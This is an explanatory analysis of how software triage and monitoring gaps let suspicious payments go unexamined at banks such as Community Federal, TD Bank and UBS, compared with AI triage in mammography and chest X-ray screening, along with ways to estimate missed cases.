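The bank's payment business had grown quickly since 2020 and included cross-border transfers involving foreign financial institutions. In its order, the OCC found that the bank had not adequately adjusted its alert thresholds to this growth or to the accompanying riskier products and international payments. A second system then triaged the alerts. Because of "several deficiencies in its logic, data, and methodology," it closed alerts that should have gone to a person, and it closed "a very high percentage of all ingested alerts" overall.

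Triage software can close most alerts and still work well. If 950 of 1,000 alerts are false alarms, which is close to the industry estimate, a perfect system would close those 950, but a very bad one could also close 950, including all 50 that deserved a report. Banking Dive reported that the software closed a very high percentage of the alerts that needed escalating, which would mean very low recall. The OCC's wording supports a weaker claim, that the software closed a very high percentage of all alerts and that some of those closures were wrong.

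The OCC did not publish the percentage, the number of alerts or the number of missing reports. It also did not name a vendor or disclose whether the software used fixed rules, a statistical score or a language model, so it is unclear whether this case involved AI.

It also did not describe the faults, so the following examples are hypothetical. A logic fault might make the software close an alert because it had closed an earlier one on the same customer, so that one wrong closure led to others. A data fault might make it treat a blank country field as a domestic payment. A methodology fault could arise if the bank chose the closing score by studying alerts from before its payment business grew.

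The bank's poor knowledge of its customers may have made the triage worse. The OCC found that the bank did not understand what some of its customers did or why they made certain payments. Software can't determine whether a payment is normal for a customer if the bank's records of the customer's business are wrong.

### Why closing delegates more than ranking

Suppose triage software gives the alert on the furniture shop a low score. If the software only ranks alerts, this one drops to 900th in the queue but stays open. An investigator with spare time can still reach it, a new alert on the shop can move it up, and a manager who counts open alerts will include it. If the software closes the alert, it removes it from the queue and records it as resolved.

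That record can mislead people later. An investigator who opens the shop's next alert may be reassured to see three earlier ones marked "closed", although nobody read them. The bank also no longer has a visible backlog, which is the kind of evidence prosecutors had against ABN AMRO.

The difference between ranking alerts and closing them is smaller at a bank with too few investigators. If they can read 200 alerts a day and 1,000 arrive, they may never get to the 900th. But the bank can make up for a poor ranking by hiring people to work further down the list. To correct a wrong closure, somebody first has to decide to reopen alerts marked as finished. Those alerts are still on record, so a tester can sample them without rerunning any detection rules.

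A bank that ranks alerts by risk score needs little new technology to close them automatically, because it can add a cutoff to the same score. Banking Today (2025) describes a bank that began by scoring alerts so that staff could focus on the riskiest ones. Its long-term goal was an "auto-clear mechanism" that would dismiss low-risk alerts with no manual work. Many banks have been wary of that step. In a presentation on AI in compliance, Drozd (2024), a consultant, noted a "hesitancy to auto close" and wrote that banks were focusing on making investigations more efficient.

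### What the bank must do

The order does not ban auto-closing. It sets general goals for the monitoring program and leaves most of the methods to the bank, subject to the OCC's review of its plans.

| Subject | What the bank must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Use rules, thresholds and filters that suit its risks, with controls to ensure the program works, including after a product launch | How to test a threshold |
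| Triage | Handle alerts effectively and on time, taking account of what it knows about the customer | Whether software may close alerts, and whether people must check a sample |
| Model validation | Nothing specific | Whether and how to validate the triage software |
| Independent testing | Audit the whole compliance program, report faults promptly to the board or its audit committee, and confirm the repairs | Whether auditors must reopen closed alerts |
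| Look-back | Hire an outside consultant to look for unreported suspicious activity and check the quality of past reports | The period and method, which the bank proposes |

The OCC's order has no article on validation, which is its clearest difference from Bank of America's 2024 order. That order requires periodic independent validation of models and thresholds. *Community Banks Order Signals Fintech Partnership Scrutiny*, a law firm's commentary in Law360, advises banks to validate their models and test their thresholds regularly, especially when they add products or customers. This is sensible advice. Although the order does not require it, Community Federal would struggle to show that it handles alerts effectively without testing the software that closes them.

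The audit requirement responds to failures by the bank's internal auditor, who had not identified the program's weaknesses and had left high-risk areas out of the audit. An auditor who samples only the alerts that investigators handled learns nothing about the alerts that software closed, even if every sampled file shows careful work.

The look-back could have the same gap. American Banker expects it to include alerts that the software closed, and it should, but the article on the look-back does not mention them. The OCC can insist that they be included when it reviews the consultant's proposed scope, and can widen the review later. The consultant must report how many customers, accounts and transactions it examined, and list every report it recommended that the bank declined to file.

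The bank must also employ enough qualified staff. Small changes in a high closure rate have a large effect on their workload. If software closes 95% of 10,000 monthly alerts, investigators receive 500. If the bank corrects the software and the closure rate falls to 85%, they receive 1,500. The order also requires the bank to clear backlogs promptly, and the cheapest way to do that is to let software close more alerts. The OCC would therefore need to watch the closure rate and the backlog together.

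### An action based on binding rules

The agencies issued SR 26-2, their revised model guidance, on April 17, a week before the date of the order and about a month before its announcement. The timing made no legal difference because the OCC relied on three regulations, and the order does not mention the old or new model guidance. The regulations require a bank to have an anti-money-laundering program, report suspicious activity, and search its records when FinCEN asks about named suspects. The order's docket number dates from 2025, so the case apparently began before the revision, and a bank of this size would usually fall outside SR 26-2 anyway.

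Examiners can use the program rule to object to untested software if they show that the bank's program is not reasonably designed. Here the OCC pointed to breakdowns in internal controls and to weak independent testing and staffing. It also found a violation of the reporting rule but published no count of missing reports. The program rule partly answers the worry that examiners can no longer act early, but it is too broad for a bank to work out how many closed alerts to sample.

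### The bank's response

A spokesperson told American Banker that the bank takes the order seriously, began improving its compliance "well before" the order, and has made significant investments since mid-2024. The bank expects to resolve the remaining matters "over the coming months." Its current anti-money-laundering officer joined after the period the OCC examined. The spokesperson declined to say whether the bank had chosen its consultants.

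The OCC imposed no fine and did not stop the bank from growing or taking on new partners, although it reserved the right to penalize the bank later. It had already warned the bank in a 2020 agreement, which required a strategic plan that included steps to control money-laundering risk. American Banker found that five of the seven directors who signed the 2026 order had also signed that agreement. The bank's published statements do not include the number of alerts its software now closes.

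### AI agents that prepare decisions

Most of the AI agents that banks described publicly in 2025 and 2026 gather evidence or draft a decision for a person. First National Bank of Omaha, which has $34.6 billion in assets, reported that agents halve the time needed to research alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, from the software's vendor, Nasdaq Verafin, describes one agent that works on sanctions alerts and another that works on the extra checks banks make on higher-risk customers. David Dawson, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer, explained that investigators started from different points when they collected information by hand.

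The bank software company FIS is building a similar agent with the AI company Anthropic. CFOtech reports that the agent collects evidence from a bank's systems and compares the activity with known crime patterns before an investigator reviews the case. FIS expects it to cut investigations from hours to minutes. The banks BMO and Amalgamated were helping develop it in May 2026, and FIS planned a general release in the second half of the year, according to Security Point Break's *AI agent analyzing financial transactions for anti-money laundering compliance in banking systems* (2026).

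The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) found in June 2026 that banks were using AI to summarize cases, triage alerts and draft reports, but that few ran autonomous agents in their core detection systems. It expects "supervised augmentation" in the near future, in which people define the risks and decide when a case must go to a person. HKMA wrote that more than half of financial institutions use AI in risk functions, but fewer than a third have fully integrated model governance.

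Researchers have mostly designed their systems to keep people involved. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, the language model outputs a proposed decision with supporting evidence and a statement of uncertainty, and investigators remain accountable for the outcome. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) covers the whole path from alert to report, with structured handovers to people.

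An agent that only drafts reports can still filter what people see. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system for writing suspicious activity reports in which a planning agent decides which specialist agents to activate, such as one that looks at high-risk countries or one that looks at unusually frequent payments. If the planner leaves out the country specialist, the investigator may receive a draft that never mentions where the money went. A bank could test for this by running the specialists that the planner left out on a sample of cases.

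### Agents that close alerts

Some agents make the final decision on an alert. *The Agentic Oversight Framework*, a paper by Sardine, which sells such agents, reports that they resolved more than 98% of alerts in routine identity checks on customers. In more complex work, such as sanctions screening and checks of negative news, they resolved about 55%, and the rest went to human reviewers.

Sardine also reports that its agents were more consistent than people and in some cases reached 100% precision, compared with less than 95% for human reviewers. Precision is the share of decisions of a given kind that are right, and it can be high even when an agent misses many of the alerts that deserve a report. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts deserve a report, and an agent closes 550 alerts, 11 of them wrongly. The agent is right in 98% of its closures, but it has discarded 22% of the alerts that deserved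 a report.

KPMG's *Scaling agentic AI in financial compliance* says that regulators "simply won't accept AI as the final actor" on a case. It also reports that agents eliminate 80% to 90% of false-positive sanctions alerts. Unless a person approves each closure, the agent is the final actor on the alert, and no case opens. If nobody checks an alert, only the agent has judged it a false positive. KPMG's claim about regulators is also too strong for alerts, since the OCC did not forbid Community Federal from closing them automatically.

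Supervisors have been firmer about who is responsible. Raymond Chan, who heads anti-money-laundering work at HKMA, said that AI applications now sometimes make decisions instead of merely assisting (The Standard, *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA*, 2026). He added that HKMA would never accept a bank blaming a machine for a problem with the bank's controls.

### Checks on automatic closures

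The strictest control is to have a person approve every closure. An article for community bankers (The NewsLink Group, 2025) recommends this because auto-closing "removes your ability to defend decisions in hindsight." That overstates the problem, since software can record the evidence and reasons for a closure more fully than a hurried analyst would. But a detailed record is a poor defense of a wrong decision if nobody checked whether such decisions were right.

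Human approval can also become a formality. KPMG reports that summarization tools cut the time investigators spend preparing a case from 45 minutes to seconds. But an investigator who approves a summary sees only what the software retrieved, and may miss a fact contradicting the obvious explanation that they would have found by gathering the evidence themselves. To measure the effect, a bank could give some alerts to two investigators, one with the agent's draft and one without it, and compare their decisions.

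Another control is to test the agent on tricky alerts that call for judgment in context, as ABA Banking Journal (2025) suggests compliance officers do. A bank could keep a fixed set of these alerts and rerun it whenever the vendor updates the language model or someone edits the agent's instructions, because either change could alter which alerts the agent closes. Like other planted cases, these alerts reveal only the weaknesses that the testers thought of.

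Good logs make later checks possible. *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, by Rahmat Lim & Partners, describes a framework MAS published in 2026 that covers how agents' actions are authorized, when human oversight begins, and what is recorded at each decision. For a closed alert, the log should at least identify the software version, the data it used, and whether anyone looked at the alert.

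Of these controls, only checking a sample of closed alerts directly estimates how many the software should not have closed. One bank in HKMA's 2024 review checked a sample of its automatic dismissals, but HKMA's 2026 report gives no rate of wrongly closed alerts for any bank. A bank can build this check into the software by having it send investigators a random 2% of the alerts it would otherwise close, unmarked and mixed in with their other alerts.

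Suppose the software would close 9,500 of 10,000 alerts a month, and investigators find 100 reportable alerts among the other 500. The random 2% adds 190 alerts to their queue. If two of those 190 are reportable, the bank can estimate that about 100 of the 9,500 are, and that the software's recall is only about 50%. Two reportable alerts in one month are weak evidence, but after a year the bank would have reviewed 2,280 randomly selected alerts. It would also have reliable human decisions on alerts the software would have closed, which it could use to retrain the software.

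## TD Bank: transactions that no filter examined

At Community Federal, detection rules examined payments and raised alerts, but software closed alerts that people should have read. At TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, most payments never reached a rule. In October 2024 the bank and its US holding company agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges over their anti-money-laundering program. The *Statement of Facts* in their plea agreement with the Department of Justice, which both companies accepted as true and accurate, reports that the bank's automated system failed to monitor 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value from January 1, 2018 to April 12, 2024. These were more than 14.6 billion transactions worth over $18.3 trillion. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), which sets out the charges against the holding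 company, gives the same $18.3 trillion total and puts the monitored share at about 8%.

By these figures, the average unmonitored transaction was about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000. TD was therefore mostly watching its larger payments, but launderers can split large sums into small payments.

Most of the $18.3 trillion was probably legitimate, and prosecutors described it as a mix of lower- and higher-risk transactions. FinCEN, which fined TD $1.3 billion, found that the bank had willfully failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions. That is less than 0.01% of the unmonitored total, but the figure includes only what investigators had found by then. FinCEN also ordered a look-back, which is a review of past transactions.

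### How the gap lasted

TD began limiting what it monitored as early as 2008. After about 2011, its monitoring system left out most checks, all transfers between accounts at the bank, and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries payroll, bills and other routine electronic payments.

Leaving some payments out of monitoring can be reasonable, since a transfer between a customer's own checking and savings accounts, for example, rarely deserves an alert. But TD never systematically reviewed whether its exclusions still made sense. In 2012 it raised its risk rating for domestic ACH payments to "medium," largely because it wasn't monitoring them. Employees then proposed rules for these payments, but an executive rejected them. Another employee tried again in 2019 and 2020, also without success.

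From 2014 until late 2022, TD added no new detection rules, which it called scenarios, for the remaining payments and made no substantive changes to the existing ones, though it removed at least nine. The OCC had told the bank in 2013 to set up a procedure for developing new rules, and in 2020 the bank's auditors found that it still didn't have one.

In April 2017 TD began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, but its monitoring system received no data on Zelle payments until March 2020. That August, TD added Zelle to two rules written for wire transfers. The rules were triggered only when a personal customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Because TD limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in any 30 days, a customer could hardly trigger either rule with Zelle alone. Executives nevertheless told the OCC in July 2021 that the bank was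 conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

Budget limits were a large part of the reason these transactions went unexamined. Under what TD called a "flat cost paradigm," each department had to keep its budget the same from year to year. The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. At a budget meeting in August 2019, executives postponed a project to develop new rules because it would mean "new data and a lot of work effort." U.S. Bank had saved money on investigators by capping alerts, but TD also saved money on the data a system would have needed to generate alerts.

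TD could have monitored the payments it left out without having people read 14.6 billion transactions. If it had set a high alert threshold for low-risk payments, most would never have raised an alert. The bank would still have had to pay for the data feeds, but it could later have lowered the threshold as a test to estimate what it was missing.

### A jewelry business with $122 million in cash

From March 2021 to March 2023, a money laundering network that claimed to trade in diamonds, gold and jewelry moved about $123 million through TD. It used at least five shell companies, which the bank knew were connected because the same people could sign for their accounts.

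The network deposited more than $122 million in cash into one account, and the monitoring system raised no alerts on it. TD used to have rules for large cash activity by businesses, but it switched them off around 2011, intending to test and recalibrate them, and did not restore them until late 2022. Prosecutors calculated that the rule for large cash deposits would have raised about 161 alerts on this account.

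The network then quickly moved about $120 million to its other accounts at TD. Such rapid movement is a common sign of laundering, but the rules for detecting it did not cover transfers between TD accounts. An employee had pointed out this weakness in mid-2019.

The 161 alerts might not have stopped the network, because somebody would still have had to investigate them and TD had backlogs. Branch employees reported the network twice, noting that the cash was "excessive for their type of industry," but the bank filed no suspicious activity report until law enforcement contacted it in April 2022, 13 months after the accounts opened. Still, two branch reports are much easier to overlook than 161 alerts on one account.

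### Why below-threshold testing could not find the gap

TD had effectively stopped its threshold tests by the beginning of 2018, and through 2022 it tested only one of its roughly 40 rules. In February 2018 another US bank, almost certainly U.S. Bank, settled a case that was partly about its own abandoned threshold tests. A senior TD executive assured an internal committee that TD, by contrast, did "a lot of analysis and work below each threshold."

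Testing all 40 would have been worthwhile but would not have revealed the missing 92%. A payment outside the system has no score, so it won't appear in a below-threshold sample, however low the bank sets the threshold.

Suppose a bank processes 1,000,000 payments a month and its monitoring system receives 80,000 of them. Of those 80,000, 100 deserve a report and investigators see 80. Another 300 deserving payments are among the 920,000 that the system never receives. A flawless below-threshold test would estimate recall at 80%, but investigators see only 80 of the 400 deserving payments:

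Overall recall = share of deserving payments that enter the system × recall within the system = 25% × 80% = 20%

The bank can't assume that the first number equals the share of all payments it monitors, here 8%, because suspicious activity may be more common in some products than in others. To estimate the first number, investigators would have to review some of the payments outside the system. A challenger model would not help if it used the same data feeds.

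### Comparing the ledgers with the monitoring system

A bank can use reconciliation to find payments that never reached its monitoring system. It lists every product and type of transaction, compares the transactions in its ledgers with those the system received, and explains each difference. The list should come from the general ledger and the payment networks' statements, because the anti-money-laundering team may not know about a product that has never appeared in its system.

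In this invented month, four types of payment have different problems.

| Payment type | In the ledgers | Received by the system | Could a rule react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wires | 50,000 | 47,500 | Yes |
| Large cash deposits | 30,000 | 30,000 | No, because staff switched the rule off |
| ACH payments | 600,000 | 0 | No |
| Phone payments | 40,000 | 40,000 | Only above an amount customers can't send |

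Comparing the counts reveals the missing wires and ACH payments. The cash deposits and phone payments would pass this check, although the system monitors neither. To check the last column, a tester can plant a suspicious pattern of each type, within the limits that apply to real customers, and see whether it triggers an alert. The bank should also compare total values and check that important fields, such as the recipient's name and country, arrived intact.

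For each deliberate exclusion, the bank can record who approved it, why, and when the next review is due. It can also refuse to launch a product until someone has filled in its row.

Testing coverage takes much less work than testing a threshold, because nobody has to judge whether a payment is suspicious. A tester picks payments from the ledger and looks for them in the monitoring system. If 5% of wires are missing, tracing 60 randomly chosen wires gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At TD, tracing two random transactions would have given a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that was missing. As in below-threshold testing, rare products need their own samples.

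Some senior managers at TD already knew that the system left out ACH payments and checks. A reconciliation could still have helped, because a figure of 92% in a written report is harder to put off than one employee's proposal for a new rule. New York's Part 504 requires institutions to identify all their relevant data sources and confirm that the data arrive in full, but it did not apply to TD Bank because TD is a national bank. FinCEN's settlement requires a review of the bank's data governance, which the agency had never imposed before.

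### UBS: an incomplete feed into a new system

TD chose to leave payments out of its monitoring, whereas UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's US brokerage, failed to monitor some by accident. FinCEN penalized the brokerage in 2018, partly for failing to monitor foreign currency wires properly. UBS expected to have a new automated system by mid-2019 but did not launch it until March 2021.

According to FinCEN's 2026 consent order, in which UBS admitted the facts, the firm connected the new system to a partial feed of foreign currency wires instead of the complete end-of-day feed. UBS first measured the problem in early 2022, using one month of data, and found that more than 5% of these wires had never reached the system. About another 12% had arrived without some of the information about the other party. Payment operations employees had also relabeled certain wires from "FX RECEIVED" to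 "FX RCVD," which kept them out of the system.

UBS had tested data quality before the launch and produced monthly reports on the model's performance, but none of those reports showed a problem. FinCEN found that no group, including internal audit and the model risk staff, was responsible for tracing wires back to their source. UBS also lacked an exception queue, a list of items that a system could not process, which would have shown staff that wires were not getting through.

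Investigators had come across an earlier clue. Before the new system, UBS monitored wires from commodities accounts with a manual report, which sometimes included wires from other kinds of account by mistake. Investigators closed the resulting alerts as "generated in error" without checking whether anything else was monitoring those wires. When an alert seems to have been misdirected, that is a good reason to find out which control, if any, covers the transaction.

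In all, UBS failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign currency wires, worth over $10.5 billion, between January 2019 and June 2023. The count includes wires whether or not they were suspicious, and some predate the new system. FinCEN fined the firm $125 million, partly for other failings, and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, fined it $20 million.

### American Express: attention to the smaller business

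The OCC's October 2026 case against American Express National Bank concerns an earlier step, when a bank decides which of its products carry the most risk. According to *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026), a republished OCC announcement, the bank's risk assessment focused on its fairly narrow range of deposit accounts and paid too little attention to credit and charge cards, its main business. The OCC found that over the past decade the bank had failed to promptly identify, evaluate and sufficiently report about $13 billion in suspected trade-based laundering, which disguises criminal money as payment for goods or services. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) took action against the parent company the same day. American Express neither admitted nor denied the findings, according to BNN Bloomberg's *American Express fined US$350M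 for insufficient anti-money laundering program* (2026).

The American Express order is much weaker evidence of a coverage gap than the TD papers. The OCC's announcement does not mention card payments missing from the monitoring system, and it also cites problems with staff expertise, independent testing and training. Bureaucracy Times' *American Express Hit With $350 Million Penalty After Regulators Identify $13 Billion* (2026) reports that the order requires improvements related to ACH activity and to how the bank prioritizes and suppresses alerts. A bank with a lopsided risk assessment could pass every comparison of counts, because all its card payments could reach the monitoring system but be checked only against rules designed for deposit accounts.

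### Exemption lists

A payment can also reach the monitoring system but go unexamined because the customer is on an exemption list, a list of customers the software skips. Like U.S. Bank's 90-day rule, these lists have a sensible purpose. They prevent repeated alerts on customers such as a supermarket that deposits cash every day. But if the supermarket is sold to a launderer, the software will keep skipping it. A corrupt employee could also add a customer to the list. At TD, five employees helped launderers open and maintain accounts, often for bribes.

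TD created something close to an exemption list for reports from its own branches. A network led by Da Ying Sze moved about $474 million through the bank between January 2018 and February 2021, sometimes depositing more than $1 million in cash in a day. Branch employees repeatedly reported these transactions to the anti-money-laundering department. The team that received such reports was understaffed and wanted fewer of them. In August 2020 a manager allowed the team to tell branches to stop reporting specific customers unless their unusual activity changed or continued beyond 60 days.

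This contradicted the bank's policy, and the customers the team named included Sze's network. Several branch employees concluded that the bank considered the activity an acceptable risk. The new procedure also had the 90-day rule's main flaw, since it suppressed warnings about customers who had just triggered others. TD eventually filed suspicious activity reports on the network, but they left out Sze himself and covered only about 70% of the suspicious activity.

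A list of what to monitor can have the same effect when it is too short. TD kept a regularly updated list of high-risk countries, but effectively monitored only transactions involving a smaller group that it called "high high risk countries." It did not update the smaller list for new risks after 2013, though executives removed many countries from the rules that used it. The Dominican Republic and Jamaica were missing from the smaller list until at least December 2023, even though employees had repeatedly found suspicious ATM withdrawals involving such countries.

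Exemptions are easier to test than missing feeds, because the system has usually received the exempted payments. The bank can rerun its rules with the exemption list switched off and have people review a random sample of the new alerts. It should also check that the numbers of examined and exempted payments add up to the number the system received. Each exemption needs a reason, an approver from outside the team whose workload it reduces, and an expiry date, so that the customer returns to normal monitoring unless someone renews the exemption.

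## Breast cancer screening: AI triage whose misses come to light

In the bank cases, missed activity mostly stayed hidden until an examiner, a consultant or a prosecutor looked for it. Breast cancer screening programs also use software to decide how much human attention each mammogram gets, but many of their misses come to light without a search, because an overlooked tumor often grows until it causes symptoms. Researchers in Sweden relied on this when they tested AI triage in MASAI, a large randomized trial.

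### One reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). The trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), describes a different procedure for half of the women. A program called Transpara gave each of their examinations a cancer-risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were about a tenth of the total. The radiologists saw the score and the program's marks on suspicious spots. They called women with the riskiest 1% of examinations back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

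At least one person therefore read every mammogram. A low score meant one reader instead of two, and it may have made that reader less careful, but the reader could still overrule it. At Merrill Lynch, no investigator saw the alerts that scored 14, so nobody could overrule the score.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the researchers excluded 19 of them from the analysis. *AI-enhanced mammography screening significantly improves breast cancer detection and reduces radiologist workload*, by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, gives the number of cancers found in the AI group and other results from which the control group's number can be calculated.

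| | AI triage | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | About 262 |
| Interval cancers (found later) | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and use "recall" for calling a woman back, but here it keeps its earlier meaning.

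*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that the AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings. That is close to the expected 45%, since nine in ten examinations had one reader instead of two.

### Counting the misses without rereading the scans

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Recall can be estimated as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. In the AI group, it is 338 out of 420.

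A bank has to review a sample of discarded items to get such a figure, and the result depends on the reviewers' judgment. The Swedish researchers could use later diagnoses instead of rereading a sample of the mammograms that radiologists had cleared. Those diagnoses came from across the whole range of scores, including any tumors the software had given its lowest score.

Not every interval cancer is a miss, however. Some tumors are too new to show at screening, and mammography cannot detect others. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the scans of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that colleagues had missed a visible cancer in 17% of cases, that the scan had been clear in 41%, and that it had shown only minimal signs in the rest.

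Randomization deals with most of this problem. The two groups in the MASAI trial should have had about the same number of unavoidable interval cancers, so a clear difference between them would come from how the scans were read. But the unavoidable cancers make a difference harder to detect. If 41% of the control group's 93 interval cancers were unavoidable, about 55 were avoidable. The researchers would accept a rise of up to 20% in the total, which would mean a rise of about a third in the avoidable ones.

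The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its target of ruling out a rise of more than 20%. It did not show that AI triage reduces interval cancers, because chance could easily produce a difference of 11 cases. Lund University's announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, has "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, which matches the count but is a stronger claim than the statistics support.

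Some of the improvement in recall probably came without any reduction in interval cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and about 355 in the control group, and chance is unlikely to explain all of that gap. Screening with AI probably found some tumors that would otherwise have surfaced after the two years, and perhaps some that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Finding either kind raises measured recall without preventing an interval cancer. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

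Measured recall also depends on how long researchers wait for missed cancers to appear. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software in Britain with 39 months of follow-up and found that the first radiologist to read a scan had a recall of only 43.7%. A single reader misses more cancers than two do, but longer follow-up also reveals more cancers that count as misses.

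That study also shows how useful known outcomes are. The researchers could run new software on old mammograms, and it flagged 25% of the interval cancers. When they then tried the software at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new scans differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset the threshold. Interval cancers could not have revealed the problem so quickly. The MASAI results on interval cancers came out three years after the last woman joined, so a program that relied on interval cancers alone could use a faulty threshold for years.

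The trial tested one AI system in one country. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of work published up to 2025, found no other randomized trial showing an increase in cancer detection. Before-and-after comparisons showed larger gains, which the review advises treating with caution. HSBC's figures for its new monitoring system also come from a before-and-after comparison.

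### When no radiologist reads the scan

A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a filter much more like the ones banks use. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI system Transpara labeled every examination scoring 1 to 7 as normal, without a radiologist. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. To measure the misses safely, the researchers also had two radiologists read all 31,301 women's scans as usual.

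The AI strategy labeled 19,917 scans normal without a human reading them and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for ordinary reading. It also raised the share of women called back from 4.8% to 5.5%, more than the researchers' limit allowed. The ordinary readers found 11 cancers among the scans labeled normal, or about one in 1,800. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis scans (layered images of the breast), although these made up less than half of the total. A program that tracked only its overall miss rate could overlook this weakness.

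The Córdoba figures also provide a real test of capture-recapture, which estimates how many cases two models both missed. Together, the two strategies found 252 cancers, including 174 that both found. The formula gives a total of about 259, so both would have missed only seven. But at the Swedish rate, a group of this size would have about 50 interval cancers. The estimate of seven is probably much too low, even allowing for differences between the programs and for cancers that would not have been visible on any scan. A likely reason is that faint tumors are hard for both software and radiologists to see. The trial could not use interval cancers to compare the strategies, because each woman had her scan read both ways.

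Some hospitals can already buy software that reports scans by itself. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, signs off normal chest X-rays "without a radiologist read," according to Sectra's product page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that it was the first product with the European CE mark for this use, and that UK law still prohibits the practice because a person must sign every report. Breast screening may be next, as the company Vara received European certification in September to do the same for normal breast scans, according to a short news item by Blake (2026), *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*.

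AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a comparison with clinicians' reports in which ChestLink labeled 9,821 X-rays normal. Clinicians had reported something abnormal in 426 of them, and 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant, about one in 650 of the X-rays labeled normal.

Storey, Chung and colleagues (*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, 2026) tested a rival program for a year at five British hospital sites, where it scored X-rays without affecting anyone's care. They found 31 clinically significant misses and give a miss rate of 0.05%, calculated over all 63,083 X-rays. The program labeled only 12,422 of them normal, so the miss rate among the scans it would have removed was 0.25%, or one in 400.

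Even the right miss rate gives little information about recall. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two studies that show this.

| | Danish hospitals | Indian healthcare sites |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays | 1,100 | 3,033 |
| Labeled normal by the software | 130 | 1,010,825 |
| Of these, actually abnormal | 10 | 1,011 |
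| Miss rate among "normal" scans | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| Recall | 99.1% | 66.7% |

The Indian software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet it had by far the lower miss rate because nearly all the X-rays there were normal.

The Danish study, which tested ChestLink, also raises doubts about using radiologists' reports as the standard of comparison. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* puts the sensitivity of the radiologists' own reports at 72.3%. A test that treats such reports as correct will not count as a miss any abnormality that both the software and the radiologist overlooked.

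### Monitoring after launch

MedImaging's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays Without Radiologist Involvement* describes how a hospital introduces ChestLink in stages. The software first goes through the hospital's old scans, then drafts reports that radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff check, and finally reports alone. Staff get a daily summary of the cases it handled. Oxipit says the audits from the supervised stage continue once the software works alone.

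The summary helps staff trace a decision but cannot show that a scan was normal. Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals usually find reporting errors by comparing radiologists' readings, which they can't do when no radiologist reads the scan. They suggest having radiologists report a random selection of the scans that the software labeled normal, which is the same as below-threshold testing. They also suggest mixing normal scans into radiologists' work so that they don't lose their sense of what normal looks like. Bank investigators who see only high-scoring alerts could similarly lose their sense of what normal activity looks like.

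A patient with a missed lung tumor will probably return with symptoms, but that helps measure the software's performance only if someone links the new diagnosis to the old X-ray. Nash and colleagues doubt that reports of harm would be enough, because hospitals report few problems with medical devices. Breast screening programs, by contrast, treat the interval cancer rate as a key measure of quality, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*.

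### What a bank supervisor could create

Missed money laundering doesn't later cause symptoms, as a missed cancer can, but a supervisor could have banks collect the traces it leaves. It could require every bank to look up the customers named in subpoenas and other official inquiries and record what its filter had done with each one. Bank of America could test its Event Processor this way. The count of misses would be incomplete and skewed toward the crimes that police investigate, so it would not give the bank's recall.

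**A control group** is the element that a supervisor could create most directly, and it would make an incomplete count of misses much more useful. Suppose a bank randomly assigns half of its customers to a new filter and leaves the rest under the old one. If police eventually uncover only one in five of the launderers each filter missed, the bank can still compare the two filters. The comparison fails if police are more likely to uncover misses in one group than in the other. The bank would also have to keep connected accounts in the same group, because a network like the one at TD could otherwise have shell companies in both.

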